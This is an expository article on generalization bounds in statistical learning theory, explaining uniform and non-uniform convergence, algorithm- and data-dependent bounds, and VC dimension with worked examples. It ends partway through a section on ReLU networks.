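# Types of generalization bounds: uniform and non-uniform convergence, and dependence on data and algorithm

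## The learning problem and what a generalization bound says

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how badly a trained model can do on new data, given how it did on its training data. Such theorems are the main product of statistical learning theory, which goes back to the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis from the late 1960s on, and to the framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. Bounds are needed because we can observe a model's error rate on the training data but not its error rate on unseen data, which is the one that matters. They differ in what they assume and in what their value depends on. Some give the same value for every model that a learning procedure might return, while others give a value that varies with the model. The value may also depend on the training data or on the procedure itself. *Generalization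 bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) uses these differences to classify the bounds that researchers have tried on neural networks.

### Samples, hypotheses and errors

The usual setting is supervised classification with two labels. In the weather example from *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005), the input x is a set of readings such as air pressure and cloud cover, and the label y is "rain" or "no rain". An unknown distribution D over pairs (x, y) determines how likely each combination of readings and weather is. The training sample S is m such pairs drawn independently from D (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed").

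A hypothesis h is a function from inputs to labels, such as a rule that turns any set of readings into a forecast. A learning algorithm A takes the sample S and returns a hypothesis, A(S). The hypothesis class H is the set of all hypotheses the algorithm could return, such as all the functions a given neural network can compute with different parameter settings.

The true error ε(h) of a hypothesis h is the probability that it mislabels a new pair from D. Its training error ε̂(h) is the share of the m training examples that it mislabels. The generalization gap is ε(h) − ε̂(h). If the rule "it never rains" fails on 38 of 100 recorded days, its training error is 0.38, but its true error might be 0.5.

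Generalization bounds assume that the new data come from the same distribution D as the sample and that the draws are independent. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his model. It holds only roughly for the weather, where one wet day tends to follow another. The theorems do not apply when the source of the data changes. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on tweets.

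### A hypothesis fixed in advance

Suppose we fix a single hypothesis h before drawing the sample. It then errs on each example independently with probability ε(h), so counting its mistakes is like counting heads in m flips of a coin with bias ε(h). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the observed share of heads differs from the bias by more than a given amount.

The proof is short. Let Zᵢ be ε(h) minus the number of mistakes (0 or 1) on example i. Each Zᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length one, and the average of the Zᵢ is exactly the generalization gap. For any λ > 0, the gap is at least t when e^(λΣZᵢ) is at least e^(λmt). Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds c with probability at most its mean divided by c) then gives

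P(gap ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λmt) · E[e^(λΣZᵢ)].

Because the draws are independent, the expectation on the right splits into a product of m factors, and a lemma of Hoeffding's bounds each factor by e^(λ²/8). The whole right-hand side is then at most e^(−λmt + mλ²/8). The best choice, λ = 4t, leaves

P(gap ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2mt²).

Set the right-hand side equal to a small number δ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

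ε(h) ≤ ε̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0122. A hypothesis that mislabels 3% of the sample therefore has a true error of at most about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.95%, by cutting δ a hundredfold to 0.0005, widens the margin only from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Halving the margin with δ fixed takes four times as many examples.

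The probability in this statement is over samples. The true error of h is fixed, while its training error varies from sample to sample. The parameter δ is the chance of drawing an unusual sample, one on which the training error is below the true error by more than the margin.

### Why choosing by the sample breaks the guarantee

The hypothesis in that argument does not depend on the data, so no learning takes place. A learning algorithm uses S to pick a hypothesis that does well on it, and Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) states that the inequality just derived does not carry over to a hypothesis picked this way. The proof requires the Zᵢ to be independent and have mean zero. When h depends on the sample, replacing one example can change h and therefore its mistakes on all the other examples, so the Zᵢ may no longer be independent. Their mean also shifts away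 from zero, because the algorithm selects hypotheses that make few mistakes on these examples.

Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after giving each candidate one trial shot. A poor archer rarely hits the bullseye, but with enough poor archers, one of them probably will and be chosen. Similarly, a hypothesis that is wrong half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten examples right. Among 1,024 such hypotheses whose mistakes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 63%. An algorithm that selects a hypothesis with a perfect record will then return one whose true error is 50%.

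Another of Seldin's examples shows how wrong the fixed-hypothesis formula can be. The task is to predict from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day of the month. There are 2n students, the class H contains every assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers, and the sample consists of n students. Some assignment in H always fits the sample perfectly. But at least half the students are not in the sample, and the algorithm can only guess on those, so its expected true error is at least 25%. With n = 10,000 and a training error of zero, the formula above would give a true error of at most 1.2%.

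One solution is to hold out some examples for testing. If the algorithm chooses its hypothesis before anyone looks at the m test examples, the hypothesis is fixed in advance with respect to them, and the coin-flip argument applies. Langford recommends this test-set bound for reporting results, but he also gives two reasons for wanting bounds that use the training sample itself. First, held-out examples can't be used for training, and for some natural pairs of algorithm and problem, training on them would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0. Second, many algorithms choose hypotheses on the assumption that training accuracy tracks true accuracy, and a bound on the training sample can show when that assumption is sound. Seldin adds that if held-out data are used to pick the best of several models, the chosen model's error on those data is again biased downwards.

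### The general form of a bound

A bound for a learned hypothesis has to pay for the selection somehow. Valle-Pérez and Louis write the general form roughly as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

ε(A(S)) − ε̂(A(S)) ≤ capacity / m^α,

where the exponent α lies between 0 and 1. The capacity is a measure of the complexity of the algorithm, of the data, or of both. It usually contains a term in ln(1/δ) too, which is why the confidence level does not appear separately. The fixed hypothesis is the simplest case, with α = 1/2 and a capacity of √(ln(1/δ)/2), and nothing in it pays for selection because no selection took place. For a real algorithm the capacity must be larger, and most of the disagreement between kinds of bound is about what it may depend on.

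The exponent depends mainly on what the bound assumes about the data. Agnostic bounds assume nothing about D. They can limit the gap, but they cannot guarantee a small true error for every distribution, because the No Free Lunch theorem shows that all algorithms do equally badly on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible labellings. Realizable bounds assume that the algorithm always reaches zero training error, which depends on both the algorithm and the data. If the algorithm can express any function and minimizes training error, the assumption requires only that the labels be free of noise, meaning that the same input never has two different labels. When the training error is zero, the gap equals the true error, so a bound on the gap also bounds the true error.

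Agnostic bounds typically shrink like 1/√m and realizable ones like 1/m. The fixed hypothesis again shows why. If its true error is ε, the probability that it makes no mistake on m independent examples is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the realizable counterpart of the earlier formula: with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the sample has

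ε(h) ≤ ln(1/δ) / m.

At m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.03%, about forty times smaller than the 1.2 points from Hoeffding's inequality. Langford attributes the difference to the variance of coin flips. The training error of a hypothesis with true error ε has a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)/m). For ε near one half this is of order 1/√m, which limits how precisely a sample can estimate the error. A coin that almost never lands heads varies far less, and when ε is about 1/m, the standard deviation is also about 1/m. The realizable case also requires a weaker conclusion. We only have to rule out that a bad hypothesis made no errors on the sample, while in the agnostic case we have to estimate an error that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

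The two rates are the ends of a scale. A sharper inequality than Hoeffding's, which both Langford and Seldin give, has the form

ε(h) ≤ ε̂(h) + √( 2ε̂(h) ln(1/δ) / m ) + 2 ln(1/δ) / m.

When the training error is zero, the middle term vanishes and the bound shrinks at a rate of 1/m. With a training error of 1% on 10,000 examples, the bound adds 0.3 percentage points to the training error instead of 1.2. Some of the looseness of a published bound can therefore come from using a crude inequality rather than from the capacity term.

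### Vacuous and tight bounds

A correct bound can still be uninformative. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what holds trivially, such as an error of at most 100%. A stricter usage also counts as vacuous any bound no better than the error of random guessing, which is 50% with two equally common labels. A tight bound is close to the true error. For example, a bound of 20% on a network whose true error is 2% is neither vacuous nor tight, and it would be a poor guide to which of two good networks is better.

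This became a serious problem with deep learning. An overparameterized network, one with far more parameters than training examples, can usually fit even random labels. It can represent an enormous number of functions that fit the sample perfectly, and nearly all of them predict badly on new inputs. Training still tends to return one that predicts well, so a bound that covers every function training might have returned is much too large.

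### An example with 128 inputs

The difficulty already appears in a problem from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, that is small enough to work through by hand. The inputs are the 2⁷ = 128 strings of seven bits, all equally likely. A hypothesis assigns yes or no to each string, and H contains all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such functions. One function in H, the target, supplies the correct labels without noise. The algorithm receives the labels of m = 64 strings and returns a function that gets all 64 right. The confidence parameter is δ = 0.05.

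Mingard and colleagues train on 64 distinct strings. This differs slightly from independent draws, which could repeat a string, but the two fixed-hypothesis bounds above still hold. Hoeffding's inequality applies unchanged to draws without replacement, as Seldin notes, and a function that gets some strings wrong is even less likely to be correct on all 64 distinct strings than on 64 independent draws.

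The sample gives 64 of the 128 answers, so 2⁶⁴ functions in H (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) fit it. Mingard and colleagues consider an unbiased learner that picks one of these at random. It does no better than chance on the 64 unseen strings, so its true error over all 128 strings is 25% on average. They also trained neural networks on samples of the same size until the training error was zero, as it is for the unbiased learner. When the target function was simple, networks with a strong bias towards simple functions made far fewer mistakes on the unseen strings than the unbiased learner did.

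Two reference points help in judging any bound on this problem. The returned function is right on the 64 strings it was trained on, so its true error cannot exceed 50%, and any bound above that is vacuous. If someone had instead written down a function before the draw and then found it correct on all 64 strings, the realizable formula would bound its error by ln(20)/64, or 4.7%, which allows at most five wrong answers among the 128. The random learner's function is also correct on all 64 strings, but it gets 32 of the 128 wrong on average.

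## The classification: what the bound's value may depend on

Valle-Pérez and Louis sort bounds by what each bound assumes about the learning algorithm and by what its capacity may depend on. In a bound's formal statement, the assumptions appear in the quantifiers (phrases such as "for every hypothesis") and their order. The arguments of the capacity function f show which information the bound uses.

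### The order of the quantifiers

Write gap(h) for ε(h) − ε̂(h), and P_S for a probability over samples S. The bound for a hypothesis fixed in advance then has the form

for every D and every h: P_S[ gap(h) ≤ f / m^α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here "every h" is outside the probability. Each hypothesis has its own set of unlucky samples, on which its training error is much too low, and this set has probability at most δ. But the sets differ between hypotheses, so every sample could still be unlucky for some hypothesis.

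The problem with 128 bit strings is an extreme example of this. A function that is wrong on exactly 64 strings fits the sample perfectly only if the sample consists of the other 64, which has a probability of about 1 in 2.4 × 10³⁷. Yet for any sample, H contains one function that is right on the 64 sampled strings and wrong on all the others, so its gap is 50 percentage points.

An algorithm-independent bound has "every h" inside the probability:

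for every D: P_S[ for every h in H: gap(h) ≤ f / m^α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Now there is one set of unlucky samples for the whole class, with total probability at most δ. On any other sample, the inequality holds for all hypotheses at once, including the one the algorithm picks. The theorem's only assumption about the algorithm is that A(S) lies in H.

Such a bound is uniform if its value is the same for every h. Its capacity is then f(H) if it depends only on the class, or f(H, S) if it also depends on the sample. The bound is non-uniform if its value may vary with the hypothesis, in which case its capacity is f(h) or f(h, S). Despite the name, a non-uniform bound also holds for all hypotheses simultaneously.

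An algorithm-dependent bound drops "every h" and concerns only the hypothesis that the algorithm returns:

for every A in 𝔄 and every D: P_S[ gap(A(S)) ≤ f(A, S) / m^α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The set 𝔄 contains the algorithms that meet some assumption, for example that replacing one training example never changes the output much. If 𝔄 contains only one algorithm, Valle-Pérez and Louis call the bound algorithm-specific. They add that analyses of a particular algorithm usually rely on only some of its properties, so the results often apply to other algorithms too.

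A bound of the form f(A, S) can have an advantage over one of the form f(h, S), even though h is just A(S). *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives the simple example of an algorithm that ignores its sample and always returns the same hypothesis h₀. Suppose that h₀ is right on all 64 sampled strings, and that the unbiased random learner also returns h₀ on this sample. Then f(h, S) must have the same value for both, while f(A, S) can be 4.7% for the constant algorithm, whose hypothesis does not depend on the sample, and much larger for the random learner, whose functions are wrong on a quarter of the strings on average.

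By definition, an algorithm-independent bound has an f that depends on A only through its output. Otherwise, as Valle-Pérez and Louis point out, one could collect a separate bound for every algorithm with outputs in H and call the collection a single algorithm-independent bound.

### The grid

Valle-Pérez and Louis split each of these categories by whether the capacity depends on the sample. The grid here shows their classification with one example per cell.

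| | Algorithm-independent: uniform | Algorithm-independent: non-uniform | Algorithm-dependent: built on non-uniform convergence | Algorithm-dependent: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-independent | VC dimension bound | Structural risk minimization (SRM) bound | (empty) | Uniform stability bound |
| Data-dependent | Rademacher complexity bound | SRM bound with data-dependent subclasses | Margin bound | Non-uniform stability bound |

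The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels on the inputs in the sample. SRM bounds rank hypotheses, or subclasses of them, and assign a larger capacity to those further down the ranking. Margin bounds use how confidently a model classifies its training examples. Stability bounds use how much the algorithm's output changes when one example changes.

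In their review of deep learning, Valle-Pérez and Louis treat non-uniform bounds only as a step towards algorithm-dependent ones, which explains the heading of the third column.

### Why one cell is empty

To derive a bound in the third column, we start from a non-uniform bound with capacity f(h) that holds for every h in H. We then assume that, given a sample S, the algorithm can only return hypotheses from some smaller set H(S). The largest value of f(h) within H(S) is a valid capacity for every algorithm that meets this assumption. Because H(S) changes with the sample, this maximum depends on S even if f does not, so the resulting bound always belongs in the data-dependent row.

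For example, suppose someone gives each of the 2¹²⁸ functions on bit strings a complexity score before the draw and proves a bound whose capacity is that score. Suppose the algorithm always returns a function with the lowest score among those that fit the sample. H(S) is then the set of lowest-scoring functions that fit S, and the capacity is their score. The capacity is low when a low-scoring function supplied the labels and typically high when the labels are random, even though the scores are fixed. Valle-Pérez and Louis give the support vector machine as a real example. It chooses the boundary between two classes that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, so H(S) contains only classifiers with the largest possible margin on S.

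An assumption that excludes the same hypotheses for every sample just defines a smaller hypothesis class. The maximum of f(h) over that class is data-independent, but it gives an ordinary uniform bound for the class, which belongs in the first column and so does not fill the cell.

"Data-dependent" covers two different situations here. If the original capacity was f(h), the sample affects the bound's final value only through the hypothesis that training returns. If it was f(h, S), the sample also affects the value directly, as it does when we measure a margin on the training examples. Valle-Pérez and Louis say that most of the bounds they review in this column rest on a data-independent capacity.

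### Two senses of "stronger"

One bound can be stronger than another by assuming less, and so covering more cases, or by giving a smaller number. A bound that covers more cases often has to give a larger number. On the bit-string problem, a uniform bound for all 2¹²⁸ functions covers every possible algorithm. But every sample has a function with a gap of 50 points, so a uniform bound with 95% confidence must be at least 50 points on at least 95% of samples. For a function with no training errors, such a bound can show only that the true error is at most 50%, which we already knew. Letting the capacity depend on the sample does not help, because the largest gap is the same on every sample.

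If we assume instead that the algorithm is constant, the fixed-hypothesis formula applies. With m = 64 and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap to 15.3 points. This bound is much smaller, but it does not apply to any algorithm that learns.

Some steps in Valle-Pérez and Louis's grid add no assumptions, although they write that the number of assumptions grows, "roughly speaking", from left to right and from top to bottom. Going from f(H) to f(H, S) or f(h) lets the capacity use more information, but the theorem still holds for the same algorithms and distributions. Stability is an assumption, because a stability bound does not apply to unstable algorithms. Realizability is also an assumption, and it restricts the algorithm and the distribution together.

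Using more information has a different drawback, which is that we do not know the bound's value before training. On the bit-string problem, a non-uniform bound must still be at least 50 points for the worst function on every sample where it holds. It can be small for some functions only if it is large for others. Valle-Pérez and Louis compare choosing which hypotheses to favour to making a bet. The bound is smaller than the uniform one if the algorithm and the data tend to produce the favoured hypotheses, and larger otherwise. It is valid either way, but we can expect it to be small only if we assume something about the algorithm and the data.

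This also means there is usually no single best bound. The VC bound is optimal, up to a constant factor, among uniform data-independent bounds. But when a bound's value may vary with the sample or the hypothesis, which of two bounds is tighter depends on the distributions and algorithms one expects.

### Borderline cases

Many bounds for neural networks use a norm of the weights, which measures their overall size. Suppose an engineer sets a limit of 10 on the norm before training and enforces it. The hypothesis class is then the set of networks with a norm of at most 10, and a bound with one value for all of them is uniform. If she instead trains without a limit, measures a norm of 7.3, and uses a bound based on that figure, the bound is non-uniform because its value varies with the trained network.

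She can't apply the uniform bound for networks with a norm of at most 7.3, because the sample helped to determine that number. The usual solution is to fix nested subclasses in advance, such as norms up to 1, up to 2 and so on, and to prove a uniform bound for each. If the failure probabilities add up to δ, the bounds all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. She can then use the bound for norms up to 8, although that subclass has a somewhat larger capacity.

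A bound based on a norm can also be algorithm-dependent. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe one for very wide two-layer networks. It uses an analysis of gradient descent to bound how far the weights can move from their starting values, given the training inputs and labels.

The realizable version of the VC bound is harder to place. It covers only H₀(S), the set of hypotheses in H that make no mistakes on S, and has the form

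ε(h) ≤ C · (VC(H) + ln(1/δ)) / m

for some constant C. The value is the same for every hypothesis it covers, and Valle-Pérez and Louis call it uniform and data-independent. But the set it covers depends on S, and the assumption that the algorithm always fits its sample goes beyond A(S) lying in H. By the letter of the definitions the bound is algorithm-dependent.

Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge this in a footnote and make an exception because the assumption is weak. The footnote says they will still call such bounds "algorithm dependent". This seems to be a mistake for "independent", since otherwise they would have no exception to justify, and they place the VC bound in the algorithm-independent half of their grid.

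One could also rephrase the theorem to say that any hypothesis in H that fits S has at most this true error, which requires no assumption about the algorithm. The bound then has one value for hypotheses that fit S and the trivial value of 100% for the rest, so it is non-uniform and data-dependent. The choice of phrasing matters little in practice, but Valle-Pérez and Louis note that it matters for some theorems about the limits of uniform convergence, because those theorems may not apply to bounds that cover only the hypotheses that fit S.

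A held-out validation set also gives a guarantee, but Gastpar and colleagues do not count it as a generalization bound. Formally, their bounds may use only the training set and the hypothesis or algorithm, while a validation set supplies extra examples. We could easily get around this objection by counting the held-out examples as part of S and treating training as an algorithm that ignores them, which would make the guarantee algorithm-dependent and data-dependent. Their more serious objection is that a validation set only measures performance after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes, whereas a good bound should predict behaviour in a wide range of conditions and help in designing new systems.

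An algorithm is uniformly stable if changing one training example changes the loss of its output on any input by at most β, where β is the same for every sample. "Uniform" here refers to samples, which makes the capacity data-independent, and is unrelated to uniform convergence. In the grid, uniform and non-uniform stability bounds are in different rows, while uniform and non-uniform convergence bounds are in different columns. An algorithm that always returns the same hypothesis has β = 0, however large the hypothesis class and however badly its other members predict.

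A hypothesis class is "nonuniformly learnable" if some algorithm, given enough examples, can come within any chosen margin of the true error of every h in the class. The number of examples needed may depend on h but not on D. Here h is a hypothesis that the algorithm's output is compared with, while in a non-uniform bound h is the output. The two ideas are related because the standard proof that a class is nonuniformly learnable uses an algorithm that minimizes an SRM bound.

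### Dependence on the data and on the distribution

We can compute a data-dependent bound from the sample, and it may hold for every distribution D. A distribution-dependent bound uses facts about D. Its capacity term may depend on D, for example by averaging over samples drawn from D. Or the bound may hold only for some distributions, such as those in which few inputs lie near the boundary between the two classes.

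Empirical Rademacher complexity averages over random labels for the inputs in S, so it is data-dependent. Expected Rademacher complexity also averages over samples drawn from D, so it is distribution-dependent, and computing it exactly requires knowing D.

Valle-Pérez and Louis leave explicitly distribution-dependent bounds out of their grid because they consider only quantities derivable from S. They still ask how a bound behaves under different distributions. For example, the value of a data-dependent bound may tend to be higher on images with scrambled labels than on the same images with correct labels, whereas a VC bound has the same value on both.

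### Other ways of sorting

*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (Viallard, Emonet and colleagues, 2024) uses narrower definitions. Its uniform convergence bound holds for every h in H, and its algorithm-dependent bound holds only for the hypothesis that the algorithm learns from S. In both, the bound's value cannot depend on the hypothesis or the sample. Neither definition therefore includes non-uniform bounds or stability bounds whose value varies with the sample.

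The definitions also allow the bound to depend on the distribution D, because they state that for any D there exists a bound with the required property. A bound based on expected Rademacher complexity therefore qualifies. The smallest uniform bound for a given D is then the smallest number that the largest gap in H exceeds with probability at most δ, and we would need to know D to calculate it.

Viallard and colleagues define a third type of bound for their own results, whose value may depend on both h and S. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ for a hypothesis drawn at random from a posterior, a sample-dependent distribution over hypotheses. Because the theorem does not cover every h at once, it would count as algorithm-dependent in the 2020 grid.

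Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, sort bounds by the set over which they take the worst case. This may be a fixed set W of parameter settings, a random set W_S that depends on the data, or a set W_{S,U} that also depends on the algorithm's own randomness U. A typical random set contains the settings that training passes through. The survey's general template is

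largest gap in W_S ≲ √( (complexity of W_S + dependence of W_S on S + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

The middle term is needed because the sample helped determine the set. It is practically impossible to calculate for the optimizers used on deep networks. Some recent bounds replace it with a stability assumption, but they limit the average gap over samples and have no 1 − δ guarantee. Bounds of this kind are both uniform over the visited set and algorithm-dependent, and the 2020 grid has no column for that combination.

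Gastpar and colleagues classify bounds by whether they depend on the algorithm and whether they depend on the distribution. They discuss three of the four combinations and omit bounds that depend only on the distribution, a category that would include expected Rademacher complexity. Information-theoretic bounds, which measure how much the algorithm's output reveals about its sample, depend on both the algorithm and the distribution.

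The table compares how the four schemes would classify the same bounds. The table's PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of hypotheses drawn from a posterior, and its capacity term grows as the posterior moves away from a prior fixed in advance.

| Bound | Valle-Pérez and Louis | Viallard and colleagues | Gastpar and colleagues | Leroux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Rademacher, fixed class | Uniform, data-dependent | Neither uniform nor algorithm-dependent, since it varies with S | Independent of algorithm and distribution | Fixed set, uniform |
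| Margin bound on a trained network | Algorithm-dependent | Neither, since it varies with h and S | Independent of algorithm and distribution | Not included |
| PAC-Bayes with a fixed prior | Non-uniform; algorithm-dependent when applied to trained networks | Neither, since it varies with the posterior | Independent of algorithm and distribution | Fixed set with a posterior |
| Uniform stability | Algorithm-dependent, data-independent | Algorithm-dependent | Algorithm-dependent | An assumption used to derive other bounds |

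The two papers disagree most clearly about margin bounds. Valle-Pérez and Louis call them algorithm-dependent because, in applications, an assumption about training determines which hypotheses and margins to expect. Gastpar and colleagues classify them by the explicit formula, which contains the class, the hypothesis and the training set but no property of the algorithm. Both descriptions are accurate. A general margin bound is valid for every hypothesis, and the algorithm matters only in arguing that the bound's value will be small.

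How a bound is classified matters because Gastpar and colleagues prove that no bound independent of both algorithm and distribution can be tight in every overparameterized case. They apply this result to margin bounds and most other bounds proposed for neural networks, though they accept that other researchers may reasonably define the categories differently.

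## Uniform bounds: VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

For a uniform bound, the set of samples that are unlucky for at least one hypothesis must have probability at most δ. The simplest way to bound this probability is the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

### Finite classes

If H is finite, we can allow each hypothesis a failure probability of δ/|H| instead of δ. These add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no hypothesis in H fails. Putting δ/|H| into the two fixed-hypothesis formulas gives

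ε(h) ≤ ε̂(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

for every h in H, and

ε(h) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

for every h in H that makes no mistakes on the sample. The term ln|H| is the price of selection, and it grows slowly. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin in the first formula is 1.2 percentage points for one hypothesis and 2.9 points for a million.

The class of all functions on seven-bit strings is far larger than that. Its ln|H| is 128 ln 2 ≈ 88.7, and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. With 64 examples, the second formula gives (88.7 + 3.0)/64 ≈ 1.43, so the bound on the true error is 143%, which is vacuous. Lowering the bound to 10% takes about 917 examples, although there are only 128 strings. A sample of 917 independently drawn strings has about a 90% chance of including all 128, and any function that fits such a sample has no errors.

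Some of this looseness comes from the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of the unlucky samples as if they never overlapped. For the 1,024 hypotheses that each had a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten examples right, the sum is 100%, while the true chance that at least one would do so was 63%. The overlap is much greater when hypotheses resemble each other. Two functions that differ on one string out of 128 fail on nearly the same samples, but the union bound counts the shared samples twice. For an infinite class the sum is useless, so we have to count something other than hypotheses.

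### Counting labellings

There are infinitely many rules of the form "rain if the pressure is below a". But on m days with different pressures, these rules produce only m + 1 different sequences of forecasts, because the forecasts depend only on where a falls among the m readings.

The growth function τ_H(m) is the largest number of different labellings that H can produce on any m inputs. It is m + 1 for the pressure rule and at most 2^m for any class. H shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

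The pressure rule has a VC dimension of 1. It can give either forecast for a single day, but for two days it can never forecast rain at the higher pressure and no rain at the lower. Rules of the form "yes if x lies between a and b" have a VC dimension of 2, because they cannot label three increasing values of x yes, no, yes. Linear classifiers with n inputs have a VC dimension of n + 1.

In all these cases the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) both give the example of classifying a number x by the sign of sin(ax). This class has one parameter but an infinite VC dimension, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can produce any labelling of suitably chosen points, however many there are. The VC dimension can also be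 much smaller than the size of a class suggests. A finite class needs at least 2^d members to shatter d points, so its VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. It can be smaller still, as with the pressure rule, which has a VC dimension of 1 even if the barometer shows only a million different values.

Sauer's lemma connects the VC dimension to the growth function. If the VC dimension is d, then

τ_H(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

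where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. For m > d + 1 the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d. Up to m = d the growth function is 2^m, and beyond that it grows only polynomially. For example, a linear classifier that uses ten weather readings has d = 11. On 10,000 days it can produce at most about 2 × 10³⁷ of the 10³⁰¹⁰ conceivable sequences of forecasts.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the lemma through the stronger claim that the number of labellings H produces on a set of inputs is at most the number of its subsets, including the empty one, that H shatters. H shatters no subset with more than d members, so the number of shattered subsets is at most the sum above, which counts all subsets with d or fewer members.

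The proof is by induction on the number of inputs. For any input x, the number of labellings of the full set equals the number of labellings of the remaining inputs, plus the number of those that occur with both answers at x. By induction, the first number is at most the number of shattered subsets that leave out x. Also by induction, the second number is at most the number of subsets of the remaining inputs shattered by the labellings that occur with both answers. H shatters each of these subsets together with x, so the second number is at most the number of shattered subsets that contain x. Adding the two bounds proves the claim.

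### From labellings to a bound

We can't simply replace |H| with τ_H(m) in the finite-class formula. Two hypotheses that agree on the whole sample may have different true errors. The list of labellings also depends on the sample, but the union bound requires a list fixed before the sample is drawn.

Symmetrization solves this problem with a second, imaginary sample S′ of m examples. Seldin shows that the probability that some h has a gap larger than t is at most twice the probability that some h has training errors on S and S′ that differ by more than t/2. This holds when m is large enough that e^(−mt²/2) is at most one half. The second probability doesn't involve the true error, so only the labels that each hypothesis gives to the 2m inputs in S and S′ matter. H can label these inputs in at most τ_H(2m) ways.

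Now imagine drawing the 2m examples first and arranging them in pairs, then flipping a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into S and which into S′. The labellings are fixed before the coins are flipped, so the union bound applies to them. For any one labelling, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the coins put many more mistakes into one half than into the other. One version of the result, from the textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, is

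P( some h in H has |gap(h)| > t ) ≤ 4 τ_H(2m) e^(−mt²/8).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and applying Sauer's lemma gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all h in H,

|gap(h)| ≤ √( 8 (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) / m ).

For the linear weather classifier with 10,000 days and δ = 0.05, this is 28 percentage points. A more careful analysis removes the factor ln(2em/d) and leaves the usual agnostic VC bound,

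|gap(h)| ≤ C √( (VC(H) + ln(1/δ)) / m ),

at the price of a constant C that theorists usually leave unspecified.

In the realizable case, Valle-Pérez and Louis give the bound C(VC(H) + ln(1/δ))/m on the error of every hypothesis that fits the sample. The guarantee in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David has an extra logarithm, so its error bound is of order (d ln(m/d) + ln(1/δ))/m.

A small example shows that we can't drop the logarithm if the bound must cover every hypothesis that fits the sample. Suppose there are 1,400 equally likely inputs, and the correct label is always "no". H contains the function that always answers no and, for each input, the function that answers yes on that input alone. This class has VC dimension 1. After m = 10,000 independent draws, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one input has not appeared. The function that answers yes on a missing input then fits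 the sample but has a true error of 1/1,400, about seven times VC(H)/m. If the number of inputs grows suitably with m, this ratio grows like ln m, so no constant C is large enough for all m.

A good algorithm can avoid the logarithm, in this case by answering "no" until it has seen a "yes". *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result that the best algorithm for a class has expected error of order VC(H)/m on the worst realizable distribution.

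### The sense in which VC bounds are optimal

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give upper and lower limits on the sample size needed for every hypothesis in H to have a gap below t with probability 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. Each limit is a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/t². So a bound on the gap that depends only on H, m and δ and holds for every distribution can be smaller than the agnostic VC bound by at most a constant factor.

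The bound is optimal in the worst case, meaning that some distribution produces gaps about as large as the bound allows. That distribution need not resemble real training data.

A second lower limit applies to algorithms. If H shatters a set of 2m inputs, then for any algorithm there is a distribution on which some hypothesis in H makes no errors but the algorithm's true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. As with the student ID numbers, the labels in the sample carry no information about the labels of inputs outside it. A class with infinite VC dimension is therefore not PAC learnable. For classification with two labels, a class with finite VC dimension has uniform convergence, and any algorithm that minimizes training error learns it.

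The functions on seven-bit strings shatter all 128 strings, which is twice the sample size of 64. So for every algorithm, including the training of a neural network, there is a distribution on these strings for which it fails in this way. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained did well because their targets were simple, but a bound that has to hold for every distribution cannot be tightened for simple targets.

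### The VC dimension of neural networks

Most of the networks in this literature consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the largest VC dimension of any ReLU network with W weights (including biases) and L layers lies between c · WL ln(W/L) and C · WL ln W, for some constants c and C.

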